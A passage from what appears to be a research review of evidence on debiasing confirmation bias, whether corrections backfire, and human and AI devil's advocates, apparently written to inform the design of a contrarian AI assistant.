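Morewedge and colleagues also checked whether the training carried over to new kinds of problem. The game taught three of the six types of confirmation-bias problem in their test. Eight weeks later, players had improved by 0.65 on the untaught types and 0.24 on the taught ones, though the difference was not significant after adjusting for earlier scores. This is encouraging, but all six types were short test questions, and players had recently seen similar ones.

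Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tried a 40-minute version, with a short lecture and a group exercise, on people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. Confirmation bias fell among both the 56 analysts and the 116 master's students who completed the study. The analysts had been less biased from the start, even on questions outside their field. Like the original, this study had no untrained group. It is only a partial replication because it tested people straight after the training and three members of the original team took part.

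In the same study, people's ratings of how biased they were compared with others were unrelated to their confirmation bias scores, both before and after training. So users who press an assistant's "challenge me" button only when they feel biased would often press it at the wrong time.

### Does the training transfer to real decisions?

A common objection to debiasing training is that people apply it when they know they are being tested and forget it afterwards. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to answer this objection with students at HEC Paris, a business school. The students played the same game and also had to solve a business case in one of their courses. Different teachers ran the two, and nobody told the students they were connected.

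In the case, each student leads a motor-racing team and decides whether to race or withdraw. The possible winnings favour racing, but the engine sometimes fails. A graph of the temperatures at which it has failed looks inconclusive on its own. Students have to compare it with a second graph of races without a failure to see that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

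Among the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, which was the wrong choice. Among the 182 who had, most (58.8%) still chose to race. According to the paper's abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the drop from 72.2% to 58.8% is a reduction of about 19%, or 13 percentage points.

Students chose their own training session, so the groups were not random. Those who trained early scored higher on a short test of the tendency to question intuitive answers. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores, grades and other differences. It also remained among the 94 students who trained within three days of the case, where 48% of those who trained before it and 73% of those who trained after it chose to race. If the effect arose only because keener students trained earlier, it should have been smaller in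 this group.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Of the 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks before the case, 63% chose to race, nine percentage points below the untrained group. With so few people, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

The result is also hard to interpret because withdrawing was the right answer for every student, so training that merely made them more cautious would have looked like a success. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but their written reasons suggest that they looked at the evidence in a less one-sided way, which counts against caution as the whole explanation. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, an article about the experiment, goes too far in treating the result as an answer to the worry that training makes people overcorrect. To test for overcorrection, researchers would need a second case in which racing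 was the right choice. The article does acknowledge that this is a single field experiment and needs replication.

The two papers also disagree about what the game taught. Sellier and colleagues say it included Wason's 1968 card puzzle, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Morewedge and colleagues list that puzzle among the types the game did not teach. If Sellier and colleagues are right, part of Morewedge and colleagues' evidence for transfer came from a familiar problem. The racing case, at least, was clearly different from anything in the game.

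### Warnings, prizes and accountability

Simply telling people about a bias does little to reduce it. Mussweiler and colleagues report experiments by Wilson and others in which anchoring did not shrink when researchers warned people about it and told them which way it would pull their answers. To use such a warning, people have to guess how far the anchor has moved their answer and correct by that amount. A prize for the best estimate didn't help either. *Magic of Figures*, a working paper on anchoring, likewise reports that detailed information and financial incentives didn't help.

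Incentives change behaviour in other areas, such as exercise and smoking, but a reward for accuracy helps only if people know how to be more accurate. Morewedge and colleagues warn that such a reward can even make bias worse, because people put more effort into the wrong method.

Accountability, or expecting others to judge one's answer, has a mixed record for a similar reason. Kruglanski and Freund found in 1983 that people who were more worried about being evaluated showed less anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that participants in that experiment could calculate the right answer if they tried. Participants can't do this in the usual anchoring tasks, so extra effort helps less.

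### What the meta-analyses add

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) give the best summary of the training experiments in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They found 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants, all in educational settings. In the 41 studies they could pool, training had a small effect, reducing bias by 0.26 standard deviations (interval 0.14 to 0.39).

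This average is far below the 1.09 for the game, and probably a better guide to what training usually achieves, since the trials had control groups. It may still be too high, because Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort its result, and saw some sign that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. The average also covers many cognitive biases besides confirmation bias. Swaryandini and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people use what they learn outside the classroom.

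In *Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's announcement of the results, the researchers stressed feedback on one's own judgments and said that training on several biases had helped most. They stressed feedback again in a commentary for Springer Nature Communities and added that the effects were modest even when the training worked.

Some educators doubt that such general training can work at all. EducationHQ's *National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight* quotes the educational psychologist John Sweller, who argues that people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it. The trials provide some evidence against the strongest version of this view, but mostly for the tasks the training targeted. Knowledge doesn't guarantee critical thinking either, as the car experts showed.

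*Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, a systematic review, counts 60 of 87 studies as at least partly successful, and many of them used methods such as considering the opposite. But the review is of limited help on confirmation bias, because the studies mainly targeted excessive optimism, the effects of wording and the neglect of background statistics. The count also doesn't measure how large the effects were.

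### Ranking the methods

The evidence supports two methods for countering confirmation bias, practice with feedback and considering the opposite. Practice with feedback ranks higher because more trials support it and there is some evidence that its effects last for weeks. Considering the opposite has had fewer and smaller tests, but an assistant could use it more easily during a conversation.

| Rank | Method | Evidence on confirmation bias | Evidence beyond the immediate task |
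|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training with practice and feedback | Large gains in before-and-after tests; small average effect in controlled trials of many biases | Gains still present after eight weeks; one non-random field experiment |
| 2 | Considering the opposite, with one or a few reasons | Better than an appeal to fairness in two experiments | Similar results for anchoring and overconfidence; little on whether it lasts |
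| 3 | Explanation without practice, as in a video | Smaller gains than the game, with no untrained group | Small gain after eight weeks |
| 4 | Accountability | Little direct evidence | Helps with anchoring when people can work out the answer |
| 5 | Warnings, appeals to fairness and prizes | Appeals to fairness do worse than considering the opposite | Warnings and prizes fail against anchoring |
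| 6 | Demanding many counterarguments | No direct evidence | Increases hindsight bias |

The top two methods differ in what they change. In a review of bias in organizations, Fasolo and her co-authors distinguish debiasing from choice architecture, which changes how a decision is presented. Training is meant to keep working after people close the program, but an assistant that brings up counterevidence changes what they see while they are using it, and they may go back to their old habits when they stop.

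These experiments also provide little evidence about resistance. In Paris, all but two of the 318 students accepted an offer of free training that promised better managerial decisions. The participants in Pittsburgh received $30 per session. Neither group faced a program that disputed their views on politics, health or their own plans, and nobody asked whether they would have returned for more training.

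## Experiments on corrections: whether counterevidence backfires

Most debiasing methods ask people to find fault with their own thinking, whereas a contrarian assistant tells them that they are wrong. Many researchers and journalists came to fear that such corrections strengthen the beliefs they target. Later, much larger experiments have mostly found that people who see counterevidence usually move towards it, though the shift is often small and short-lived.

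The fear comes mainly from two studies, one about the death penalty and one about Iraqi weapons.

### The death-penalty experiment

For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about the same two studies, which the researchers had made up. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. For each study, students first read a card that gave only the result, then a longer account with criticisms and replies. After each step, they rated how far their views had shifted, on a scale from −8 to 8.

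Both groups preferred the study that supported their view. Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher for quality than the other one, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. This is attitude polarization, in which people who disagree move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

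The lopsided ratings are plausible because *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker.

The evidence for polarization is weaker. All 48 students saw mixed evidence, so there was no control group. The researchers also asked students how much their views had changed, instead of comparing their views before and after. A firm supporter of the death penalty might answer "more in favour" just to show where they stand. When students had read only a study's result, both supporters and opponents reported moving towards that result. Once they had also read the details and criticisms, supporters reported becoming more in favour of the death penalty and opponents more against it, whichever study they had just read.

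Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found polarization on the death penalty when people reported how their own views had changed. But according to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), no replication that measured views before and after has found it. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that some people do polarize, but infrequently. They also pointed out that a person who goes from no opinion to a moderate one has formed a position rather than become more extreme.

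Guess and Coppock then repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people and got the same pattern. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points towards it, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points away. But these 118 people were part of a larger experiment, with 686 people, that included the comparison the original lacked. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the reverse, or another combination, including studies with no clear result.

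With this comparison, the polarization disappeared. On a seven-point scale, people who read two studies supporting deterrence rated their belief in it about one point higher than people who read two against, and the gap was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. People can evidently rate an unwelcome study harshly and still be influenced by it. A user who complains that an assistant's arguments are poor may therefore still be influenced by them.

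### Iraqi weapons and the backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the term "backfire effect" famous. In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students also read a paragraph about the Duelfer Report, which had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active program to make them before the invasion. All the students then rated how far they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before US troops arrived.

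In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version of this experiment with 197 students, who also read articles on other issues. One article quoted Bush as saying that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue, and the correction explained that revenue had fallen sharply. The table shows how many students agreed with the false claim in the two experiments where the correction backfired.

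| Claim | Group | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

These are large increases in small groups. If half of the 33 conservatives saw the correction, the difference on Iraq is about five people.

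When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006, the correction instead made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research failed to persuade liberals but didn't backfire, and an experiment on a claim by the film-maker Michael Moore found no significant effect. Two of the five experiments showed a backfire effect, both among conservatives.

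Nyhan and Reifler suggested several reasons why the Iraq result had reversed. Conservatives might have come to care less about the war, or followed the Bush administration to other justifications for it, or answered differently because the question was simpler. The wording of the first question looks like a problem, because a conservative who had just learned that investigators found no weapons could reasonably conclude that Saddam had hidden them, and could only say so by agreeing with the statement.

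### Larger tests of political corrections

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, chose polarized issues on which corrections would be expected to backfire. Across five experiments, they tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none reliably backfired. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that in their early results on 36 issues, only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a simpler wording of it did not.

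Guess and Coppock looked for the effect on three issues. Besides the death-penalty experiment, they showed 1,169 people videos for or against raising the minimum wage, and gave a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans a chart about gun laws. The gun experiment began about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings should have been running high. They estimated 24 effects, splitting people by what they had thought beforehand, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. The remaining one was tiny and not significant. (A later note, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, corrects participant counts and a misprinted table but changes no conclusion.)

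Guess and Coppock also looked separately at people with extreme views, supporters of each party and people who cared a lot about the issue. The only hint of a backfire was among people who thought gun control was unimportant, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it disappeared after they adjusted for the number of comparisons. They acknowledge that averages can't rule out a backfire in particular individuals. If 10% of people moved away from the evidence and 90% moved towards it, the average could still show a shift towards the evidence.

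*Processing political misinformation*, which tested corrections of claims by Donald Trump, found no backfire in either of its two experiments. Research on vaccines followed a similar course to the work on Iraq. Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2014 that correcting a vaccine myth made wary people less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler found this again in 2015. But Velez and Liu (2024) note in a review in *Confronting Core Issues* that a direct replication in 2017 did not find this effect. In 2020, Nyhan and Reifler, with Wood and Porter, published two experiments in which fact-checks of Trump made even his supporters' beliefs more accurate.

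These experiments are strong evidence that political corrections don't usually backfire, partly because some come from the researchers who first reported the effect. They also count against the simplest version of motivated reasoning, in which people reject whatever they dislike. Velez and Liu describe a 2023 study in which persuasive messages worked nearly as well when people learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed with the messages.

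### Can a correction spread the claim it denies?

The experiments so far tested for a worldview backfire effect, in which a correction would backfire because it threatens a person's politics or identity. A familiarity backfire effect would instead come from repetition. People are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, and a correction such as "the vaccine will not alter your DNA" repeats the false idea. If they later forget the "not", the correction could have helped spread the myth. An assistant that brings up claims to oppose them would have the same problem, even with users who don't mind being corrected.

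The best-known evidence that corrections backfire was an unpublished study of a leaflet listing myths and facts about vaccines. A published study from 2017 also found that a similar format increased false beliefs. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated the 2017 study with the original myths-and-facts format, an infographic, a frightening appeal and a control group. It also tested a version that listed only the myths and labelled them false, because this gives people the least to remember apart from the myth. None of the formats increased false beliefs, immediately or a week later, and the myths-and-facts format reduced them.

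The risk might be greater when people have never heard the claim. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reported such a backfire in its first experiment but did not reproduce it in two follow-ups.

In 2023, another team tested the same idea with invented news stories. In one, a football team's star player misses a match, and the chairman denies that a failed drug test was the reason, although nobody in the story has said it was. People who read such denials relied on the false explanation no more than people who read neither the claim nor the denial. This was true in an experiment with 276 people tested immediately and in another with 604 people, some of whom answered a week later.

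The team then chose stories in which readers had reason to doubt the denial. In one, a city spokesperson says a budget deficit has nothing to do with the cost of a new stadium. When the 276 participants in this third experiment explained events in their own words, these denials made them more likely to give the denied explanation. One wrote that the city had ruled out the sports arena, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". But the effect did not appear when the same people answered on rating scales. Written answers may exaggerate the problem, because people who have never heard of an explanation can hardly mention it, so any mention counts as an increase.

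If the effect is real, it comes from distrust and may be sensible, because a denial from someone with something to hide can be evidence that the claim is true. The effect could matter for an assistant whose users suspect its maker has an agenda, but it should matter less for an assistant with no obvious stake in the answer.

### How noisy questions create an apparent backfire

If the effect is so rare, one explanation for the earlier findings is that people answer survey questions inconsistently, and in small studies researchers can mistake this for a change of mind.

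Suppose everyone's real belief in a false claim is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a correction lowers it to 4. Each answer is equally likely to be 2 points too low, right or 2 points too high. The answer before the correction is then 3, 5 or 7, and the answer after it is 2, 4 or 6. The table shows the apparent change for each of the nine equally likely combinations.

| First answer | Second answer 2 | Second answer 4 | Second answer 6 |
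|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

Three of the nine changes are increases, so a third of people appear to believe the claim more strongly, even though the correction lowered everyone's real belief by a point. If researchers averaged four equally noisy questions about the claim, the errors would partly cancel out and only about 14% would appear to believe it more strongly.

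A control group shows why the increases are misleading. Without a correction, the second answer would also be 3, 5 or 7, and a third of people would go up by at least 2 points, compared with one in nine with the correction. Researchers who looked only at the corrected group might conclude that the correction had backfired on some people, when it had made increases rarer.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, found much the same pattern in real answers. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated their belief in 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat, and rated them again three weeks later. In between, some read a correction of each claim. Belief in a typical claim rose by at least 2 points in about 24% of people who saw no correction and about 13%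 of those who saw one. No claim had significantly more of these increases with a correction than without one.

Some corrected claims still had many more increases than others. A strong predictor in both experiments was how unreliable the question was, meaning how inconsistently people who received no correction answered it when asked again. This accounted for 37% of the variation between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Claims that people considered important or believed strongly were no more likely to show increases. A question can be unreliable because it is poorly worded, or because people have no settled opinion about the claim and more or less guess each time.

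Part of this relationship is automatic, since answers that vary more at random will rise more often as well as fall more often. The relationship doesn't prove that noise caused any particular published backfire. But in an earlier review of 31 studies, three of the same researchers found that 81% of the reported backfires came from single-question measures, which made up only half of all the measures.

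Small subgroups add to the problem. Swire-Thompson and colleagues know of no worldview backfire that appeared in a whole sample, and the subgroups differ from study to study. If corrections had no effect and researchers checked 20 independent combinations of issue and subgroup at the usual 5% significance level, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant backfire.

For these experiments, Swire-Thompson and colleagues recruited ordinary online survey-takers and did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists. Their results make it very unlikely that corrections commonly backfire, but are weaker evidence about the small number of people who have built their lives around a false belief.

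### Backfire findings since 2024

Most of the reassuring experiments used issues chosen by the researchers, so participants may not have cared enough to resist the counterevidence. Velez and Liu addressed this by asking people to name a political issue they cared deeply about. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments against each person's position. In the first experiment, with 1,782 usable responses, people's average certainty in their position was 97 out of 100 before they read anything.

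Even so, brief and fairly neutral arguments did not make people more extreme or more certain in the first two experiments. Participants did resist in other ways. In the first experiment, about 25% of responses to opposing arguments were disparaging, compared with 9% of responses to supporting ones. In the third, a full first-person paragraph of disagreement moved people slightly towards the middle.

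The result changed when the model wrote harsh attacks. In the fifth experiment, people read a civil argument against their position, a vitriolic one or an unrelated text. The civil argument made people less inclined to defend their position, while the vitriolic one made their position more extreme. An attack also polarized people in the fourth experiment, so the finding doesn't depend on a single test.

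This is the most credible recent evidence of a backfire, because it comes from issues that people really cared about and the effect appeared after attacks but not after civil disagreement. It fits reactance theory, which predicts that forceful wording provokes resistance. But it concerns opinions, such as whether the government should guarantee healthcare, which are often neither true nor false, so it can't show whether rudeness also makes people cling to factual errors. The practical lesson for a contrarian assistant is that it can challenge even a cherished opinion without making it more extreme, provided that it stays civil.

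Other recent reports of backfire are weaker or concern something else. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) tested short videos that warn people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them. The videos sometimes made people worse at recognizing harmless content, less confident that they could spot manipulation, and more willing to share certain manipulative posts. These effects were mostly small and varied with the context. The trouble recognizing harmless content is still relevant to an assistant that objects to everything, because it suggests that general suspicion can spread to things that don't deserve it.

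*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, found some sign that an environmental appeal reduced left-wing participants' intentions to act. The researchers warned that weak measures or participants' guesses about the study's purpose could explain this.

### What corrections leave unchanged

A correction can succeed without removing all of a false claim's influence. People often keep using a claim to explain events after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One possible reason is that people prefer a wrong explanation to none. A reader who learns that a failed drug test did not keep a player out of a match, but not what did, may go on blaming the test. Another is that the false claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering that it was false takes effort. Corrections tend to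 work better when they supply the real cause, so an assistant should explain what happened as well as reject the false claim.

The effects of corrections also fade. In the 2023 experiment with 604 people, a bare denial of a claim that readers had already seen reduced their reliance on it by 0.89 standard deviations immediately, but by only 0.39 among those tested a week later. Longer corrections may last better. Swire-Thompson and colleagues gave two or three sentences of explanation and cited a reputable source, and three weeks later corrected participants still believed the claims much less than people seeing them for the first time. The two studies used different measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

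People who accept a correction may not change the opinion that the false claim supported. In experiments by Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter, Trump's supporters accepted that some of his claims were wrong, but their opinion of him did not measurably change. Similarly, in Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, reading two studies for deterrence instead of two against moved opponents of the death penalty by about a point on whether it deters crime, but by only about 0.2 points on whether they favoured it. That needn't be irrational, since many people oppose the death penalty for reasons unrelated to deterrence. But a user who concedes every factual point to an assistant may still vote or act as before.

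The lack of a backfire also creates a risk, because people follow false counterevidence too. Guess and Coppock invented the study behind their gun-law chart and drew two versions, one showing less gun crime in states with strict laws and the other showing more. Among people who had supported stricter laws, the second version reduced support by seven or eight percentage points but barely changed their views on specific policies.

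## Experiments on assigned devil's advocates, human and AI

In most experiments on corrections, readers had no reason to think the writer disbelieved the correction, but users of a contrarian assistant have reason to doubt its sincerity because it would have objected whatever they said. Its objections are assigned dissent, or disagreement voiced because a role requires it, as when a person plays devil's advocate. Sincere dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view.

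Groups with an assigned critic tend to make better decisions than groups without one, but a sincere dissenter seems better at making people rethink. AI devil's advocates have produced small or mixed gains in accuracy, and the version most like a contrarian assistant has done worst.

### Appointing a critic

From the 1970s, management researchers tested formal ways of making groups disagree. They mostly compared three:

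- In devil's advocacy, part of the group criticizes a plan without having to offer another one.
- In dialectical inquiry, the critics also draw up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate.
- In the consensus method, the group talks until everyone can accept a plan.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in a 1986 laboratory study of business decisions. Groups using either of the first two methods made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision. Users who decide better with a contrarian assistant may likewise prefer to work without it.

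Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy also led to better decisions than the "expert approach", in which an adviser recommends a plan and nobody is assigned to criticize it. In a later paper on groups that met in person or by computer, Valacich and Schwenk credited both techniques with improving on the expert approach. The comparison is useful because an ordinary AI assistant works much like the expert.

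Researchers agree less about which technique is better. Schweiger and his colleagues found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the opposite in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task, though the devil's advocacy groups took longer. Evidence on satisfaction is also mixed. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers playing a business simulation were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus. So structured disagreement doesn't always annoy people, and they may mind it less when the critics have to offer something better.

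An assigned critic can also help by getting people to share what they know. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon gave each team member a clue that nobody else had, so the team could find the best option only by pooling the clues. In some teams, one member was told to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. Roberto (2012) reports that these teams did much better than the control teams. The researchers did not watch the advocates, but Roberto says that in his other research, advocates did more good by getting people to explore new options than by "just poking holes". A person alone with a chatbot has no colleagues who hold other clues, so this benefit may not carry over.

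De Dreu and Weingart (2003) pooled studies of unstructured conflict in working teams and found that teams with more disagreement, even about the task itself, tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. These were correlations, and failing probably makes teams argue more. Still, they are a reason not to assume that more disagreement is always better.

### Assigned against sincere dissent

None of these comparisons shows whether it matters that the critic is playing a part. To find out, researchers have to keep the arguments the same and change only what people believe about the person making them.

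Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes one such experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and exchanged arguments with three other people, whose contributions the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In one version, the third person agreed as well. In the others, the third person made the same case for a high award, word for word, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

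Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly listed thoughts that supported their original view, thus showing the confirmation bias the exercise was meant to counter. Sincere dissent led people to think about the case in more varied ways.

One explanation is that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. If they assumed that the advocate privately agreed with them, they had good reason to dismiss the objection. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by adding two more kinds of advocate, one whom participants knew to hold the assigned position and one whom they knew not to. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. Sincere dissent did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who held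 the assigned position.

Information alone can't easily explain that last result. Under Bayes' rule, a sincere dissenter's objection should count for more because it shows that someone else looked at the same case and reached a different conclusion. But an advocate known to hold the opposing view gives people the same information and was still less effective. Presenting the objection as part of an exercise seems to have weakened it.

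The comparison also holds among working adults who really disagree. For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three had privately chosen the same option, while in others one had chosen differently. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured confirmation bias by whether groups sought out information that favoured the option they already preferred. A real dissenter prevented this better than an appointed devil's advocate did.

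Confidence seems to explain part of the difference. People become surer of their choice when they find that everyone agrees with them, and then see little point in looking for problems. A colleague who really disagrees reduces that confidence before the search begins, but a devil's advocate comes in after people have agreed, and everyone knows they still agree.

### Why people defend themselves against a role

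In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter can be persuaded, can concede some points and not others, and may have noticed something that everyone else missed, so the others have a reason to work out why the dissenter disagrees. They have no such reason with a devil's advocate, who will go on objecting however good the answer is. The discussion becomes a contest, and the obvious response is to think of more arguments for one's own side.

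People who have answered the advocate may also feel that they have considered the other side well enough. They can then start to feel that their opinion has been tested when it hasn't.

Playing the role also changes how the advocate behaves. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, notes that role-players have little to gain from pressing an unpopular argument and often let the majority refute them. Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes research by Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues in which people playing the part became stressed, were overly conciliatory and often apologized. But weak arguing can't explain Nemeth's results, because her devil's advocates used the same words as her sincere dissenters.

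A language model fixes the problem of half-hearted advocacy, because it has no standing in the group to lose and will argue the hundredth objection as hard as the first. But if people get defensive because they know the advocate would have objected whatever they said, arguing harder won't help. On this evidence, an assistant that gives its own assessment is closer to a sincere dissenter than a contrarian assistant, which is still a devil's advocate.

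### An AI that objects to the group, or to another AI

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the AI experiments, with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. Each group read the profiles of eight criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat window and voted.

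The researchers deliberately trained RiskComp on biased data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten prior crimes. It was correct for 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment, 62.5% of the others, and 56% overall. Groups therefore needed to overrule it often but not always.

The devil's advocate was a second AI, built on GPT-3.5, and participants knew what its role was. It came in four designs. It objected either to the majority's first prediction or to RiskComp's, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The interactive version handled each message in three steps:

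1. It worked out whether the message was analysing the case, asking a question or doing neither, and stayed silent unless it was analysis.
2. It judged whether the writer sided with the view it had to oppose.
3. If so, it challenged the writer's reasoning in a sentence or two.

Only the interactive advocate that objected to RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (interval 0.002 to 0.269), probably around six percentage points. This evidence is fragile because the result only just reached significance, and even if none of the four designs worked, the chance of at least one significant result would be nearly one in five (assuming independent comparisons). The improvement also came mainly from ordinary defendants, not from the kinds of defendants missing from RiskComp's training data, where groups most needed a warning.

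The effects on reliance were weaker still. None of the four advocates significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The advocate that posted three criticisms of RiskComp and then nothing more slightly increased how often groups followed it when it was right, though this could easily be chance. If the effect is real, people may have taken three weak objections as a sign that the prediction was sound, which would be a reasonable inference under Bayes' rule.

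The two designs that opposed people's own views are the most relevant to a contrarian assistant, and neither had a significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were not good enough to shift a majority, or that being challenged lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Consistent with the second explanation, discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. The first explanation may matter less now, because GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current models, but the second doesn't depend on the model's quality.

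People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest of any condition, at an average of 4.1 out of 5. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups with no advocate. Chiang and colleagues think that constant argument caused discomfort. Alternatively, the advocate may have exposed real weaknesses in what people were saying, in which case the lower ratings were partly deserved.

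Even so, people rated the interactive versions of the advocate as more collaborative and of higher quality than the ones that posted criticisms and stopped. The chat logs show one group losing patience when the advocate repeated an argument. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own", and the group moved on.

### An AI that objects to one person

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested something much closer to a contrarian assistant. Their 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. After making a first choice, each participant got help from an AI in one of three roles and then made a final choice:

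- The recommender gave the AI's own answer and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyzer highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two likely ones, without recommending either.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's choice and suggested another category to consider. It did this even when the AI agreed with the participant.

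Three of the six groups had an AI that was right 90% of the time, and the other three had one that was right 65% of the time. Participants knew how accurate their AI was. In a pilot study, people working alone had scored about 80%, so the first AI was better than they were and the second was worse.

With the better AI, people were significantly more accurate when it simply gave them its answer than when it played devil's advocate. With the weaker AI, they were significantly more accurate when it analysed every option than when it took that role. The devil's advocate may have done worse because, over 20 items, someone who is right 80% of the time will face 16 objections to correct answers and only four to mistakes.

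Ma and colleagues also measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the participant also ended up wrong, and under-reliance, the share of its right answers on which the participant ended up wrong. The devil's advocate led to less over-reliance than the recommender when the AI was weaker, and less than the analyzer when the AI was better. But it also increased under-reliance, probably because people began to doubt correct answers that they and the AI had reached independently.

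This tradeoff could be worthwhile when following a bad recommendation would be disastrous and rejecting a good one would only waste time. Ma and colleagues suggest using the devil's advocate in high-risk decisions for this reason. The tradeoff is a poor one for everyday questions. When the AI was weak, the analyzer avoided it by reducing both kinds of error.

Users didn't like the advocate much either. With the better AI, they found it more mentally demanding and more complicated than the analyzer, and trusted it less than either alternative. With either AI, they were reluctant to keep working with it. Ma and colleagues suspect that people would rather be affirmed than questioned. Users may also have noticed that the advocate wasn't very useful, since it attacked correct answers four times out of five.

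The experiment was small, with just over 20 people in each group. The AI could only highlight words, whereas a current language model could present an argument. Sorting news items also didn't require people to give up any belief they cared about, so the low ratings can't be due to that. Ratings might be even lower on a subject people cared about.

### Letting several AIs argue with one another

Another approach has AI characters oppose each other while the user watches. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which GPT-4 creates five characters for a topic, such as an aerospace engineer and an environmentalist for "Should space be colonized?". Each character argues its case in turn and responds to the others. Users can edit the characters, add new ones and ask for more rounds.

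Forty people aged 18 to 34 used the system to explore four topics. They explored another four with ArgumentSearch, a search engine that sorts web passages into arguments for and against. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at material that supported or opposed their views.

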